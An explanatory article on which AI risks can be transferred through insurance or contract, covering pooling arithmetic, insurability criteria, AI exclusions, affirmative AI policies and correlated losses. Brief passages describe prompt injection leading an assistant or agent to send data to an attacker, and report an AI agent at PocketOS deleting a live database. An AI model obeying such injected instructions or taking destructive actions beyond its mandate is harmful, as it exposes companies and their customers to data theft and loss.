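# Which AI risks cannot be transferred through insurance or contract, and why that matters

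## What does it take to transfer a risk?

Risk transfer is an arrangement in which one party agrees in advance to bear a loss that would otherwise fall on another. Businesses routinely transfer the risk of fire, theft, injury and professional error. Companies that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) also face losses when a chatbot gives a customer false information, generated text copies a protected work, a software agent deletes records, or a diagnostic tool misses a disease. Some of these risks are easy to transfer, while others can hardly be transferred at all. If nobody has agreed to bear a loss, it stays with the company that caused it or the person it harmed.

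The two main ways to transfer a risk are insurance and contract. An insurer collects premiums from many policyholders and pays the losses of the few who suffer them. In a contract, two businesses that already deal with each other agree which of them will pay if something goes wrong. They may use an indemnity, which is a promise to pay specified losses or legal costs of the other side, or a liability cap, which limits how much one side can recover from the other.

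An insurance policy or contract term changes who pays for an accident but does not make the accident less likely. *Un-Insurable Generative AI Harms* (Selby, 2024) lists four things an organisation can do about a risk it has measured: accept it, spend on controls until the remaining risk is tolerable, transfer it through insurance, or give up the activity that creates it. Of these, only controls and giving up the activity reduce the number of accidents. *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025), a study for the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's international research body, warns that firms relying on insurance alone may neglect bias checks, validation of outputs and secure design.

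### Who can pass a loss to whom

Suppose an engineering firm uses an AI tool to check structural drawings. The tool misses a fault, and an entrance canopy later falls on a pedestrian. A model provider trained a general-purpose AI model and supplies it to others, and an application developer built the tool on that model. The engineering firm is the deployer, the business that uses the system in its work. The pedestrian is a third party, someone harmed by an AI system who has no contract with the provider or the deployer and so could not bargain over who would pay. The firm probably has an insurer, and the insurer probably has a reinsurer, a company that insures insurers.

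The pedestrian claims against the engineering firm. If the firm has liability cover, which pays what a policyholder legally owes to others, the insurer pays up to the policy limit. With a limit of $5 million and an award of $8 million, the insurer pays $5 million and the firm owes the remaining $3 million. The insurer then recovers part of its payment from the reinsurer. First-party cover, by contrast, pays the policyholder's own losses, such as the cost of rechecking every other drawing.

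The firm may also try to recover its losses from the application developer, and the developer from the model provider, but the contracts often leave little to recover. Jia and colleagues observe that providers of generative AI usually attach liability waivers, so that liability sits with the business that serves the customer. Courts may also hold that business liable. Selby describes how Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about the airline's bereavement fares. A tribunal held the airline liable for the chatbot's negligent misrepresentation and ordered it to reimburse the customer.

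A contractual promise is also worth no more than the assets of whoever made it. Selby points out this weakness in the copyright indemnities that AI developers offer. The promise doesn't by itself spread the loss, either. A developer who agrees to pay the $8 million must pay all of it itself, while an insurer can draw on premiums from thousands of other policyholders. Insurance can therefore cover losses that would ruin any one party to a contract.

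### Pooling and the price of a policy

Berliner (1984), in *Some Thoughts on Uncertainty, the Transfer of Knowledge and Insurability*, written at the reinsurer Swiss Re, describes an apparent paradox. An insurer has to create stability from the uncertainty it takes over from others, and in practice it usually becomes more stable as it accepts more risks. This happens because of the law of large numbers. As a pool of independent risks grows, its total loss tends to stray less from its average, relative to the size of the pool.

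Suppose an insurer has 10,000 policyholders, each with an independent 1% chance per year of a $1 million loss. Each policyholder will lose either nothing or $1 million in a given year, but the insurer can expect 10,000 × 0.01 = 100 losses. The standard deviation, the usual measure of how far a typical year is from the average, is the square root of 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 10. In roughly two years out of three, the insurer pays for between 90 and 110 losses. In a year so bad that it happens only once in 200 years, it pays for about 126.

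EU law uses the 1-in-200 year to set insurers' capital requirements. Article 101 of Solvency II, the EU's capital rules for insurers, sets an insurer's required capital at the amount needed to cover its possible losses over one year with 99.5% confidence, according to the text reproduced by EIOPA, the EU's insurance supervisor.

The premium can then be built up from three parts:

premium = expected loss + expenses + (capital charge × capital held per policy)

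The expected loss is $10,000 per policy, 1% of $1 million. Across the pool this pays for the 100 expected losses. To survive a year with 126, the insurer needs another $26 million, and it needs the money before the year begins. Investors who put up that buffer want a return for the chance of losing it. At a charge of 6% they want $1.56 million a year, or $156 per policy. (Six per cent is the rate in the EU's existing formula for a related item, the risk margin. The revised rules, which EIOPA (2026) says apply from 30 January 2027, lower it to 4.75%, and at that rate the $156 becomes about $124.)

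Expenses are the costs of selling policies, assessing applicants and checking claims. In *Some Aspects of the Economics of Catastrophe Risk Insurance*, Gollier (2005) puts these costs at up to 30% of the premium in lines like car insurance, compared with 2 or 3% in financial markets. At 30%, the premium in the example is about $14,500, of which expenses make up about $4,350 and the cost of capital is by far the smallest part.

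A firm may sensibly pay $14,500 to transfer a risk with an expected loss of $10,000, because a $1 million loss in a single year could bankrupt it. The same reasoning explains why firms bear small losses themselves. Gollier notes that when the size of a loss falls by half, the insurer's costs also fall by about half, but the value of the protection falls to about a quarter of what it was.

The $156 depends on losses being independent and on the 1% being right. If one event can hit many policyholders at once, the $26 million buffer is far too small. Getting the 1% right matters just as much, even when losses are independent. Suppose the insurer cannot tell whether the true chance is 0.5% or 1.5%, and thinks each equally likely. It still expects 100 losses on average, but in a 1-in-200 year it would now face nearly 180.

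| Policies in the pool | Expected losses | Capital charge per policy if the chance is known to be 1% | Capital charge per policy if the chance is either 0.5% or 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | $1,800 | $2,400 |
| 10,000 | 100 | $156 | about $470 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | about $15 | about $320 |

A bigger pool reduces the capital charge almost to zero when the insurer knows the probability of a loss. Otherwise the charge never drops below $300, because if the true probability is 1.5%, every policy costs $5,000 more than expected, however many the insurer sells. Biener, Eling and Wirfs (2015), in *Insurability of Cyber Risk*, therefore include a safety loading in the premium for both ordinary fluctuation in losses and uncertainty in the estimate itself. For a technology with little claims history, the uncertainty in the estimate can easily be the larger of the two.

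Reinsurance spreads risks beyond a single insurer's pool. It lets an insurer accept more and larger risks than its own capital could bear, and it lets small insurers compete with large ones. Berliner adds that spreading a risk further stops being worthwhile when it costs more than the reduction in risk is worth. Insurers of new risks tend to rely heavily on reinsurers. Selby reports that cyber insurers passed on more than 45% of their premiums to reinsurers in 2021, a far higher share than in other lines of insurance.

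### Berliner's criteria, and how generative AI measures up

In his 1982 book *Limits of Insurability of Risks*, Berliner set out nine conditions that a risk should meet before an insurer takes it on. Five are actuarial and concern the losses, two concern the market for the policy, and two concern society and the law.

The actuarial condition that the buyer should not know much more than the insurer concerns two old problems, moral hazard and adverse selection. Moral hazard is the tendency of policyholders to take less care once somebody else will pay, which matters when the insurer cannot see how much care they take. Adverse selection is the tendency of the riskiest customers to buy the most cover. If half the firms in the example had a 0.5% chance of loss and half a 1.5% chance, a price based on the average would seem too high to the safer firms. They would leave, and the insurer would have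 to raise its price for the rest.

Jia and colleagues applied all nine criteria to generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, code and other content on request.

| Criterion | What it requires | What Jia and colleagues found for generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Losses strike by chance and independently | Hard to judge, because few firms validate their systems systematically |
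| Maximum possible loss | The worst event leaves the insurer solvent | A major problem: bad code or a failure in health care or finance could do very wide damage |
| Average loss | A typical loss is moderate | A major problem: fines and reputational damage can make single incidents costly |
| Loss frequency | Enough similar losses occur to estimate from | Too little data at present, though enough losses should occur in the medium term |
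| Information | The buyer knows little that the insurer does not | A major problem: insurers struggle to check the systems or how firms manage them |
| Premium | The price covers the insurer's costs and buyers can afford it | Uncertainty pushes the price up, perhaps beyond smaller firms |
| Cover limits | The limit is high enough to be worth buying | Insurers may hesitate to offer high limits |
| Public policy | The cover is consistent with social values | Harmful or biased content may make some cover unacceptable |
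| Law | The law permits the cover and is reasonably stable | Copyright, liability and AI law are still changing |

All the most serious problems are actuarial. They are much milder for older kinds of AI, which classify or predict within a narrow task, because their failures are easier to foresee and the law on them is clearer. In the same study, Tomo Asaka of Tokio Marine points out that insurers can often assess cyber risk from publicly available data, while the evidence about an AI system is mostly held by the company that runs it. The models also keep changing, so it is hard to say when an underwriter should examine one.

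Jia and colleagues call their ratings subjective and offer them as a basis for discussion, and the table contains no loss data. The nine criteria can also be grouped differently. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which compares AI threats with the cover that insurers publicly offer, combines them into six. It lists independence of losses separately and treats average loss as part of whether anyone can assess the risk at all.

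The ratings also group a wide range of harms together. Selby separates them by how many claims one failure produces. A wrong answer to one user of one chatbot is at the low end, and an insurer can treat it much like a single-car crash. Tampering with a model is at the high end when it affects everyone who deploys the model. Any overall judgment of "generative AI" averages over these harms, so it probably makes the wrong answer look worse than it is and the tampering look better.

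A risk can also meet a criterion on paper only because the policy leaves part of the risk with the buyer. Biener and colleagues studied 994 cyber losses from a database of operational losses at companies around the world. The largest was about $13 billion, yet they judged the maximum loss manageable for insurers, partly because insurers limit how much they pay. A limit of $50 million would have covered 92% of those incidents in full. In the other 8%, the company would have borne everything above $50 million. The limit protects the insurer's solvency, but whether buyers still find such a policy worth having is a separate criterion further down the list.

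Many businesses want insurance against the risks of generative AI. In February 2025 the Geneva Association surveyed 600 businesses, 100 in each of the six largest insurance markets (China, France, Germany, Japan, the UK and the US). Every respondent used generative AI at work and had a say in buying insurance. More than 90% saw a need for cover against its risks, and over two thirds said they would pay at least 10% more in premiums to get it. Cybersecurity was the most common worry, followed by liability to customers and suppliers. Over 70% of medium and large firms said they would pay the extra 10%, compared with fewer than 40% of firms with under 50 employees.

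I would not read too much into the 10%, though, because survey respondents were stating an intention, as a percentage of what their firm already pays. None of them had to accept an actual quotation with a limit. An insurer might need much more than 10%.

The survey also found that more than 60% of medium and large firms believe their existing policies cover generative AI, but it did not check whether they do.

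Firms that use generative AI heavily, or that have already had a severe failure, showed more interest in insurance than other firms. Jia and colleagues take this as a possible sign of adverse selection, which requires a difference in risk that the insurer cannot see. They may be right, but heavy users also have more to lose, and an insurer who can see how heavily a firm uses AI can set the premium accordingly.

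### What "uninsurable" means

Selby treats the nine criteria as a checklist: a risk that fails to meet all of them is likely to be uninsurable. Gollier, an economist, thinks this kind of list too narrow. Lloyd's of London once insured against the capture of the Loch Ness monster, and insurers covered the launcher Ariane V when there were no data on its failures. Meanwhile nobody sells insurance against divorce or a missed promotion, although both are common enough for the law of large numbers to work. (The likely reason is that the buyer knows far more than the insurer about both, and has some control over them.)

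Gollier therefore defines a risk as uninsurable when, in the given economic conditions, no transfer would leave both buyer and insurer better off. Suppose an insurer unsure of its estimates needs at least $40,000 to cover a $1 million loss, but the firm would pay at most $30,000. They can't agree on full cover, but they might agree on $200,000 of cover for $7,000, with the firm keeping the other $800,000 of the risk. Gollier calls this partial uninsurability. People in the insurance trade usually use "uninsurable" in this sense, meaning that buyer and insurer can't agree on a price or limit for the cover. Better data, cheaper capital or a safer system can make agreement possible.

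Some practitioners consider other questions before price. O'Keefe, quoted in Bermuda Reinsurance Magazine's *Mistaken identity*, first asks whether there are enough data to quantify a risk and whether it could hit every portfolio at once. O'Keefe and Gollier disagree less than they seem to, because missing data and simultaneous losses are what push an insurer's minimum price above what anyone will pay. O'Keefe's example is California wildfire, which insurers wrongly considered uninsurable.

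A few kinds of loss cannot be transferred at any price. An insurer cannot cover a loss that has already happened, because no risk remains to transfer. A policy or an indemnity can also transfer only money, so the pedestrian under the canopy may receive full compensation but will still have the injury. Finally, the law or public policy prohibits some cover, in particular cover that would reward crime or deliberate harm. Leung and colleagues place "AI-washing", deliberate exaggeration of a company's use of AI, under this longstanding exclusion of intentional acts. The exclusion depends on intent rather than technology, so an insurer that refuses to pay for deliberate defamation with a generated video can still cover a firm that carelessly published a false statement from its chatbot.

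## Which AI losses do insurers cover today, and which do they exclude?

Most of the AI losses that insurers might have to pay for today fall under policies that never mention AI. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) places most of this exposure in ordinary cyber, professional and general liability policies. The paper sets out a plan for insuring AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human oversight. Insurers call cover under policies that don't mention AI "silent cover", and they are now replacing it. Some add exclusions, which remove a named cause or kind of loss from a policy. Others sell affirmative cover, which expressly names AI losses and sets terms for them.

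### Policies that never mention AI

Older policies mostly describe harms, and AI often causes familiar ones. Jones Day's *“A-Eye” on Coverage* (2026), a law firm's guide for policyholders, gives several examples: general liability cover may pay after an autonomous vehicle injures someone, employment practices cover may pay when a hiring tool discriminates, and cyber or property cover may pay for lost business when an AI logistics platform fails. The engineering firm with the fallen canopy would claim on its professional liability policy, also called errors and omissions (E&O) cover. If that policy does not mention AI, an engineer who missed the fault while using an AI tool should have much the same claim as one who missed it unaided.

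Silent cover is less dependable when a loss happens in a way the policy's drafters didn't foresee. Cyber policies typically cover unauthorised access to a computer system. But an attacker can use prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in an email that may lead a company's AI assistant to send customer files to the attacker. The assistant already had permission to open the files, so the access was arguably authorised. Leung and colleagues give this as an example of contested wording. Shumaker's *The New AI Coverage Fight*, another law firm's client alert, notes that an insurer might also argue that harm from a tool the company deployed on purpose is no accident, or that a cyber policy covers break-ins but not a model's wrong answers.

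Different parts of one loss can also fall under different policies. In 2024 fraudsters stole $25 million from the engineering company Arup by cloning a finance chief's face and voice for a video call. Coalition, a cyber insurer, has since added cover for the cost of responding to such deepfakes. Whether an insurer would also replace the stolen money depends on the victim's crime policy, for instance on whether an AI-generated video counts as a "direct" communication.

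Insurers have their own reasons to end silent cover. Trout and colleagues point out that insurers have not priced the risk, cannot see where it is building up, and learn little from AI claims because these are scattered across many kinds of policy. In one survey they cite, nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. In another, only one in five businesses described their governance of autonomous agents as mature. The two surveys differed in respondents and questions, but the gap suggests that underwriters are charging too little. Meanwhile, the broker WTW found that AI incidents rose about 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, according to Risk & Insurance's *AI Liability Is No Longer a Future Problem for Risk Managers* (2026).

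Cyber insurance went through the same process. After the 2017 NotPetya malware attack, insurers faced claims for hacking under policies written without it in mind. Lloyd's then required property reinsurance contracts to state by 2020 whether they covered or excluded cyber losses. Trout and colleagues want regulators to set a similar deadline for AI.

### What the exclusions remove

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), owned by the data company Verisk, drafts the standard wording that most US general liability insurers build on. Firms normally rely on general liability policies if they injure a member of the public, damage property or defame somebody. *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from the insurance agents' trade association Big “I”, counts at least 11 major US lawsuits over generative AI that were under way when Verisk announced the exclusions.

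The exclusions took effect in January 2026, and insurers can choose whether to attach one to a policy. They define generative AI as a machine-learning system, trained on data, that can create content or responses such as text, images, video or code. W. R. Berkley, a US insurer, has written a much broader exclusion for other kinds of policy and labelled it "absolute".

| Exclusion | Policies it changes | AI it concerns | What it removes |
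|---|---|---|---|
| Verisk CG 40 47 | General liability | Generative AI | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| Verisk CG 40 48 | General liability | Generative AI | Personal and advertising injury only, such as defamation or invasion of privacy |
| Verisk CG 35 08 | Products and completed operations | Generative AI | Bodily injury and property damage from goods sold or jobs finished |
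| Berkley "absolute" | Directors and officers (D&O), E&O, fiduciary liability | Any system that infers outputs from inputs, including predictions and recommendations | Any claim arising from the use, deployment or development of AI |

The full Berkley wording, printed in National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*, excludes losses from promises made by a chatbot. A policy with this wording would not cover an airline in Air Canada's position for what its chatbot told a customer. The wording also excludes losses from a company's failure to detect content that someone else made with AI, so a firm that uses no AI could lose cover because an employee trusted a forged document. Because the definition of AI includes predictions, the exclusion also applies to older systems such as credit scoring, which Verisk's forms do not exclude.

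Berkley's exclusion also applies to statements about AI. Directors and officers (D&O) cover pays when shareholders or others sue a company's managers over how they ran it, and a National Law Review article predicts that the first disputes will arise under this cover. Policyholder Pulse, a law-firm blog, cites *D'Agostino v. Innodata*, a securities class action over allegedly misleading statements about AI, as the kind of lawsuit that worries insurers.

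Other insurers, including Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance, have filed their own exclusions. Leung and colleagues also list exclusions for AI-generated specifications, code and drawings, which specialist insurers of architects and engineers introduced from January 2026. These matter more to the engineering firm than Verisk's forms do, because its claim belongs under a professional policy. The firm could argue that its tool checked the drawings but did not generate them, and with $8 million at stake, the insurer would have good reason to dispute that distinction.

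### How far "arising out of" can reach

Verisk's and Berkley's exclusions both apply to losses "arising out of" AI. Shumaker warns that this phrase often covers more than businesspeople expect, because a loss can be excluded if AI is connected to it closely enough, even if AI is not the only cause.

According to Lathrop GPM's *The AI Coverage Gap*, even incidental use of AI may be enough to trigger an AI exclusion, whether the company built the tool or bought it. Rosanes's *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* gives the example of a builder who uses AI only for one estimate. If that estimate contributes to a later claim, the exclusion could apply. *What construction companies should know*, by the insurance broker Gallagher, describes an AI-assisted drawing whose error contributes to a structural failure. The insurer may invoke the exclusion even though the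 project's own staff reviewed and approved the drawing.

In these examples, AI's connection to the injury ranges from strong to weak. If the AI estimate omits half the brackets a shelf needs and the shelf falls, AI plainly helped to cause the injury. If AI only drafted the email that won the job, it had nothing to do with the missing brackets. An insurer could still argue that without the email there would have been no job and no shelf. Policyholders have a good answer in the established rules, cited by Jones Day, that exclusions must be clear and that courts should read them narrowly and give words their ordinary meaning.

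Neither Jones Day nor Shumaker cites a court decision on the new wording, so the cases between these two extremes are unsettled. Both firms advise policyholders to negotiate before renewal, for instance by asking for narrower wording on causation or an exception for incidental use of AI.

### How many exclusions are in force

Rosanes reports that Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, reviewed filings with US state regulators up to 31 July 2026 and found 4,078 records of generative AI exclusions, of which 2,369 were already in force. There had been none in mid-2025.

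The 2,369 records in force are state-level filings, not policies, insurers or customers. An insurer that files the same form in 30 states would presumably appear 30 times. The records cover 49 states and the District of Columbia, an average of about 47 each. A record in force only permits an insurer to use the exclusion, so the number of policies that include one could be small or very large. Alana McMullin, a lawyer interviewed in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026), thinks wider adoption will probably follow the filings.

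The count also leaves out some exclusions because it covers only the admitted market, meaning insurers that a state has licensed and whose policy wording its regulator reviews. Exclusions are probably common among non-admitted insurers too.

Trout and colleagues report that US regulators had approved over 80% of AI exclusion forms. A separate analysis, summarised in Big “I”'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, found that seven insurers made over 60% of the filings, with Liberty Mutual and AXA alone making almost 28%. The analysts concluded that insurers were following ISO's lead rather than each judging AI independently. If so, the number of filings is weak evidence of how dangerous insurers think AI is.

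Of the 4,078 exclusion records that Trades Coverage found, 3,955 are for general liability, umbrella, package, small-business or E&O policies. Only 123 are for other kinds of policy, so these filings have left silent cover in cyber, crime and employment policies largely unchanged. Similarly, *Does AI need its own insurance market?* (Snape, 2026) found in October that dedicated AI policies were becoming more common but much of the exposure still fell under older policies.

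Many policyholders do not know whether their insurance covers AI losses. In *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*, Lucas (2026) writes that most clients of brokers have not checked their cover. Most of the medium and large firms in Jia and colleagues' survey thought they already had cover for generative AI. Many may have been right, because Verisk had not yet published its exclusion forms when the firms were surveyed, but they may since have renewed on different terms.

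### Policies that name AI

Specialist firms called managing general agents design, price and sell most affirmative AI cover, while established insurers bear the losses. A buyer who sees a start-up's name on a policy therefore knows little about who will pay claims.

The oldest product is aiSure, which the German reinsurer Munich Re has offered since 2018. It backs AI vendors' promises to their customers. For example, a vendor might guarantee that its software will read at least 98% of invoices correctly, and promise $100,000 to any customer who gets lower accuracy. If suppliers change their invoice layouts and accuracy falls to 95%, the vendor owes the customer $100,000 and Munich Re covers it. This kind of decline, which happens when real data become less like the data a model learned from, is called model drift.

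aiSure pays when there is a measured shortfall, so nobody has to sue or prove negligence. Munich Re keeps its losses predictable by limiting what it pays under each guarantee, charging by volume and receiving regular reports, which help it notice when many guarantees start to fail together. But the product only helps people who hold a guarantee, so it would not compensate the pedestrian under the canopy.

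Armilla, a managing general agent, sells liability cover for model errors and failures of AI agents. It launched the policy in April 2025 with Chaucer, an insurer at Lloyd's, and raised the limit to $25 million in January 2026. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which launched publicly in July 2025, offers up to $50 million for losses from AI agent failures such as hallucinations (false statements presented as fact), copyright infringement and data leaks.

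AIUC ties its cover to an audit against its own standard, AIUC-1. For hallucinations, the standard prescribes safeguards such as filters that check answers against source material and citations that users can follow. The agent must also pass third-party tests every quarter. By comparison, ISO 42001, the international standard for managing AI, doesn't mention hallucinations. Regular tests give an underwriter measured failure rates, which partly make up for the lack of past claims. The tests don't extend to the cloud and model providers the agent depends on.

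The audit can also hurt the policyholder. Trout and colleagues note that an insurer may be able to refuse a claim if the company has fallen out of compliance with a standard. Their account of AIUC-1 calls for some caution because Trout and two co-authors work for AIUC, as they disclose. AIUC wins customers if its standard is easy to pass, although the insurers behind its policies lose money if the standard is a poor measure of risk.

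Testudo, another managing general agent backed by insurers at Lloyd's, began covering mid-sized businesses in January 2026. HSB, a Munich Re company, introduced AI liability insurance for small businesses in March.

| Product | What triggers payment | Published limit | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| aiSure | The AI performs below a guaranteed level | Set for each guarantee | Munich Re |
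| Armilla | A claim over a model error or agent failure | $25 million | Chaucer, Axis Capital |
| AIUC | A claim over an agent's hallucination, infringement or data leak | $50 million | Insurers at Lloyd's or in similar syndicates |
| Testudo | An AI liability claim against a mid-sized business | None listed by Leung and colleagues | Insurers at Lloyd's |
| HSB | An AI liability claim against a small business | None listed by Leung and colleagues | HSB, part of Munich Re |

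More launches followed in autumn 2026. In September, McGee (2026) reported in *CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage* that CFC, a specialist British underwriter, had added affirmative AI cover to its intellectual property policy. In October, Harbor, a San Francisco start-up, raised $10 million to monitor companies' AI agents, block bad actions and back the remaining risk with its own money, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). The $10 million alone would not cover one loss at Armilla's limit.

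Trout and colleagues put the highest limit for standalone AI policies at $50 million. That would have been enough for most of the cyber losses Biener and colleagues studied, but the largest AI deployments will need ten to a hundred times as much. These policies are also expensive, scarce and often narrow. An endorsement can add AI coverage to an existing policy, but many AI endorsements have a sublimit, which is a lower cap on one kind of loss. A company with a $20 million cyber policy might therefore have only $1 million of coverage for losses that involve AI.

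Trout and colleagues think insurers could offer limits in the billions by 2030 if they share data and agree on standards. That would be very fast compared with cyber insurance, which took about 20 years to mature, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS.

Firms that lose silent cover may also be unable to buy affirmative cover. Trades Coverage found no standalone policy in the admitted market that would restore the cover contractors lose under the new exclusions. By contrast, businesses could already buy separate cyber insurance when ISO excluded cyber losses from general liability.

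### Fifty-five threats and 26 products

Leung and colleagues have made the most detailed comparison of these products and exclusions. They listed 55 AI threats, from hallucination to attacks on agents' plug-ins, and compared each with 26 insurance items: 14 affirmative products, six older kinds of policy and six sets of exclusions. Three people independently coded each of the 1,430 combinations as affirmative, silent, excluded or without a public position, using material available up to May 2026. When they could not agree, they chose the more cautious code.

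They found a visible position in only 461 of the combinations:

| Position | Combinations | Share of the 461 |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | 243 | 52.7% |
| Silent | 127 | 27.5% |
| Excluded | 91 | 19.7% |

The study codes what insurers say in public. If a product page names hallucination, the coders counted hallucination as covered, even though the policy itself may contain conditions, sublimits or exclusions that defeat a particular claim. Leung and colleagues therefore describe their figures for affirmative cover as upper bounds and expect that a study of policy wording would find substantially less cover, so the figures do not show that insurers cover about half of AI risk.

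The combinations also aren't weighted by money or frequency, so a product with a $50 million limit counts the same as one with a $1 million limit. Four products supply 137 of the 243 affirmative codes, or 56%: AIUC's with 44, Coalition's AI cyber endorsement with 41, Armilla's with 30 and Testudo's with 22. This is partly because many of the 55 threats overlap, so one broad phrase such as "AI agent failure" can count as cover for a dozen of them.

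Leung and colleagues probably undercount exclusions. They coded Verisk's forms as excluding only the three threats that the wording plainly captures, compared with 39 for Berkley's, but acknowledge that a broad reading of "arising out of" would capture many more. If Verisk's forms also excluded 39 threats, the share of affirmative positions would fall from 52.7% to about 49%.

The breadth of cover also has little to do with how often incidents happen. *Coverage Without Casualties?*, a companion paper by Leung and colleagues, matched the 55 threats to 3,054 publicly documented AI incidents from 2024 to 2026. Model drift had seven affirmative codes but no recorded incidents, while deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat, had three affirmative codes.

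Insurers may still be covering the right risks. Public records probably miss most drift, the gradual loss of a model's accuracy, because it rarely makes the news the way a fake finance chief on a video call does. Drift also suits insurers because it can be measured and the payment is capped. The incident count covers the threats people report but contains no insurance claims, so it cannot show which threats cost the most.

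### Losses some insurers decline and losses none will take

Leung and colleagues sort the threats and market positions into four tiers.

| Tier | Examples | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Affirmatively insured | Hallucination, copyright infringement, data leaks, model drift, bias | Several products name these losses, which are mostly independent and bounded by a limit |
| 2. Silent | Staff using AI without approval, attackers running up a company's AI bill | Older policies might pay, and few AI products address them |
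| 3. Actively excluded | Many of the same threats, under policies with an AI exclusion | Particular insurers prefer not to cover them |
| 4. Outside conventional insurance | Agents with an unsafe combination of powers, AI-washing, failure of a widely used model | The loss is avoidable by design, deliberate, or shared by too many policyholders |

A loss that one insurer excludes may still be insurable elsewhere. Berkley's exclusion applies to hallucinations, but Armilla, AIUC and Testudo all advertise cover for them. Berkley has chosen not to bear the risk in policies with the exclusion, perhaps because it has no price for it there. Munich Re's head of AI insurance expects exclusions to create "repurchase demand", as companies separately buy back cover they used to have. A builder who cannot find or afford a specialist policy is still uninsured for the excluded losses.

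One example in the fourth tier is an agent that can read private data, receive content from strangers and send messages out, the unsafe combination of powers that the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". An attacker can use prompt injection to make such an agent steal data. Removing any one of the three powers prevents this, so redesigning the agent makes more sense than insuring it as it is. An insurer may well cover the risk that remains after the redesign. Another example, AI-washing, falls under the old rule against insuring deliberate acts.

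Leung and colleagues think that only the failure of a widely used model is a new kind of insurance problem, because many policyholders would claim at once. None of the products they studied covers the combined loss across insurers.

Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude, for now, losses from failures of upstream model providers, including hallucinations by the underlying model. Yet hallucination is one of the losses that insurers most often advertise as covered by affirmative policies. If insurers took the advice, a policy could cover a chatbot's false answer when the deployer had configured the chatbot badly, but not when the model was at fault. Trout and colleagues admit that it is often impossible to tell these causes apart without proper technical logs. A deployer comparing policies should therefore read the terms on model providers as closely as those on hallucinations.

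### What is known about actual claims

There is little public evidence of how insurers handle AI claims. None of the affirmative products that Leung and colleagues studied has a published loss history. Armilla and AIUC had sold cover for less than two policy years, and Munich Re does not report aiSure's losses separately. A policy's advertised limit does not show how readily the insurer pays claims.

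A well-documented loss at PocketOS shows how a claim could fail. An AI agent deleted a live database, and nothing stopped it. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026), a study of how to reconstruct AI losses for insurers, found no public record of affirmative cover or of an insurer's response. It lists several policies that might have paid, including cyber, technology E&O and business interruption. But cyber and data-restoration policies commonly require a company to keep its backups separate, and the agent at PocketOS could destroy the backups along with the data. The company might therefore have failed that condition even under a policy with no AI exclusion.

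Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, agreed to a $1.5 billion copyright settlement that its insurance did not fully cover, according to its prospectus, as reported in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). The largest AI policy on the market, at $50 million, could have paid about 3% of the settlement.

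## Why can one AI failure overwhelm an insurance pool?

An insurer can usually survive one very large claim if its other policyholders have an ordinary year. Thousands of moderate claims arriving together are much more dangerous. Insurers call this accumulation risk, the risk that one event causes losses under many of their policies at once. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon made this point about AI to the Financial Times, as quoted by Leung and colleagues. He said insurers may be able to absorb a very large AI loss at one company, but they cannot readily price an AI provider's mistake that produces "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk" across many companies.

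### How correlation changes the arithmetic

In a pool of independent policies, good and bad luck mostly cancel out. They cancel less when losses tend to come together. Correlation measures that tendency. It is 0 when one policyholder's loss tells the insurer nothing about another's, and 1 when the two always lose together. If each policy's loss has variance s² (the square of its standard deviation) and every pair of policies has correlation r, then for n policies:

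variance of the average loss = s² × [r + (1 − r)/n]

The formula comes from the variance of the total loss, which is n × s² from the individual policies plus r × s² for each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs of policies. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average loss.

The term (1 − r)/n shrinks as the insurer sells more policies, but the term r does not, so the variance never falls below r × s². With a correlation of 0.01, the variance is about 0.02 × s² at one hundred policies and stays above 0.01 × s² however many more the insurer sells.

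Suppose many of the 10,000 policyholders in the earlier pool, each with a 1% chance per year of a $1 million loss, come to depend on the same AI supplier. Each year has a 1% chance of a failure at the supplier that causes a loss for half the pool. In other years, each policyholder has about a 0.5% chance of a loss for reasons of its own. Each policyholder's overall chance of a loss is still 1% (1% × 50% + 99% × 0.505%), so the expected loss is still $10,000 per policy.

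The correlation between any two policies is now about 0.24. (This is the square of the difference between 50% and 0.5%, but only because the chance of an upstream failure equals each policy's overall chance of a loss.) A year with a failure brings about 5,000 losses. Such a year comes once in a hundred on average, so the 1-in-200 year is one of them, and the insurer needs capital for 4,900 more losses than it expects. That takes $4.9 billion, compared with $26 million when losses were independent. At 6%, the capital charge rises from $156 per policy to $29,400. Even if expenses stay at $4,350, the premium rises from about $14,500 to nearly $44,000. A firm willing to pay $30,000 would no longer buy the policy, although its own risk has not changed.

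Selling more policies doesn't lower the charge. With a million policyholders, a failure would cause 500,000 losses and the charge would still be $29,400. In the independent pool, the same growth cut the charge to about $15.

The result depends heavily on how many policyholders one failure hits:

| Share of the pool hit by one failure | Correlation | Losses in a 1-in-200 year | Capital needed | Capital charge per policy |
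|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shared failure | 0 | 126 | $26 million | $156 |
| 2% | 0.0001 | 200 | $100 million | $600 |
| 10% | 0.008 | 1,000 | $900 million | $5,400 |
| 50% | 0.24 | 5,000 | $4.9 billion | $29,400 |

A correlation of 0.0001 would be almost impossible to detect in claims data, yet it nearly quadruples the charge. At 50%, past claims could be misleading. The insurer has an 82% chance of going 20 years without a failure, during which it would see about 50 losses a year instead of the expected 100. Competitors looking at the same record might well cut their prices.

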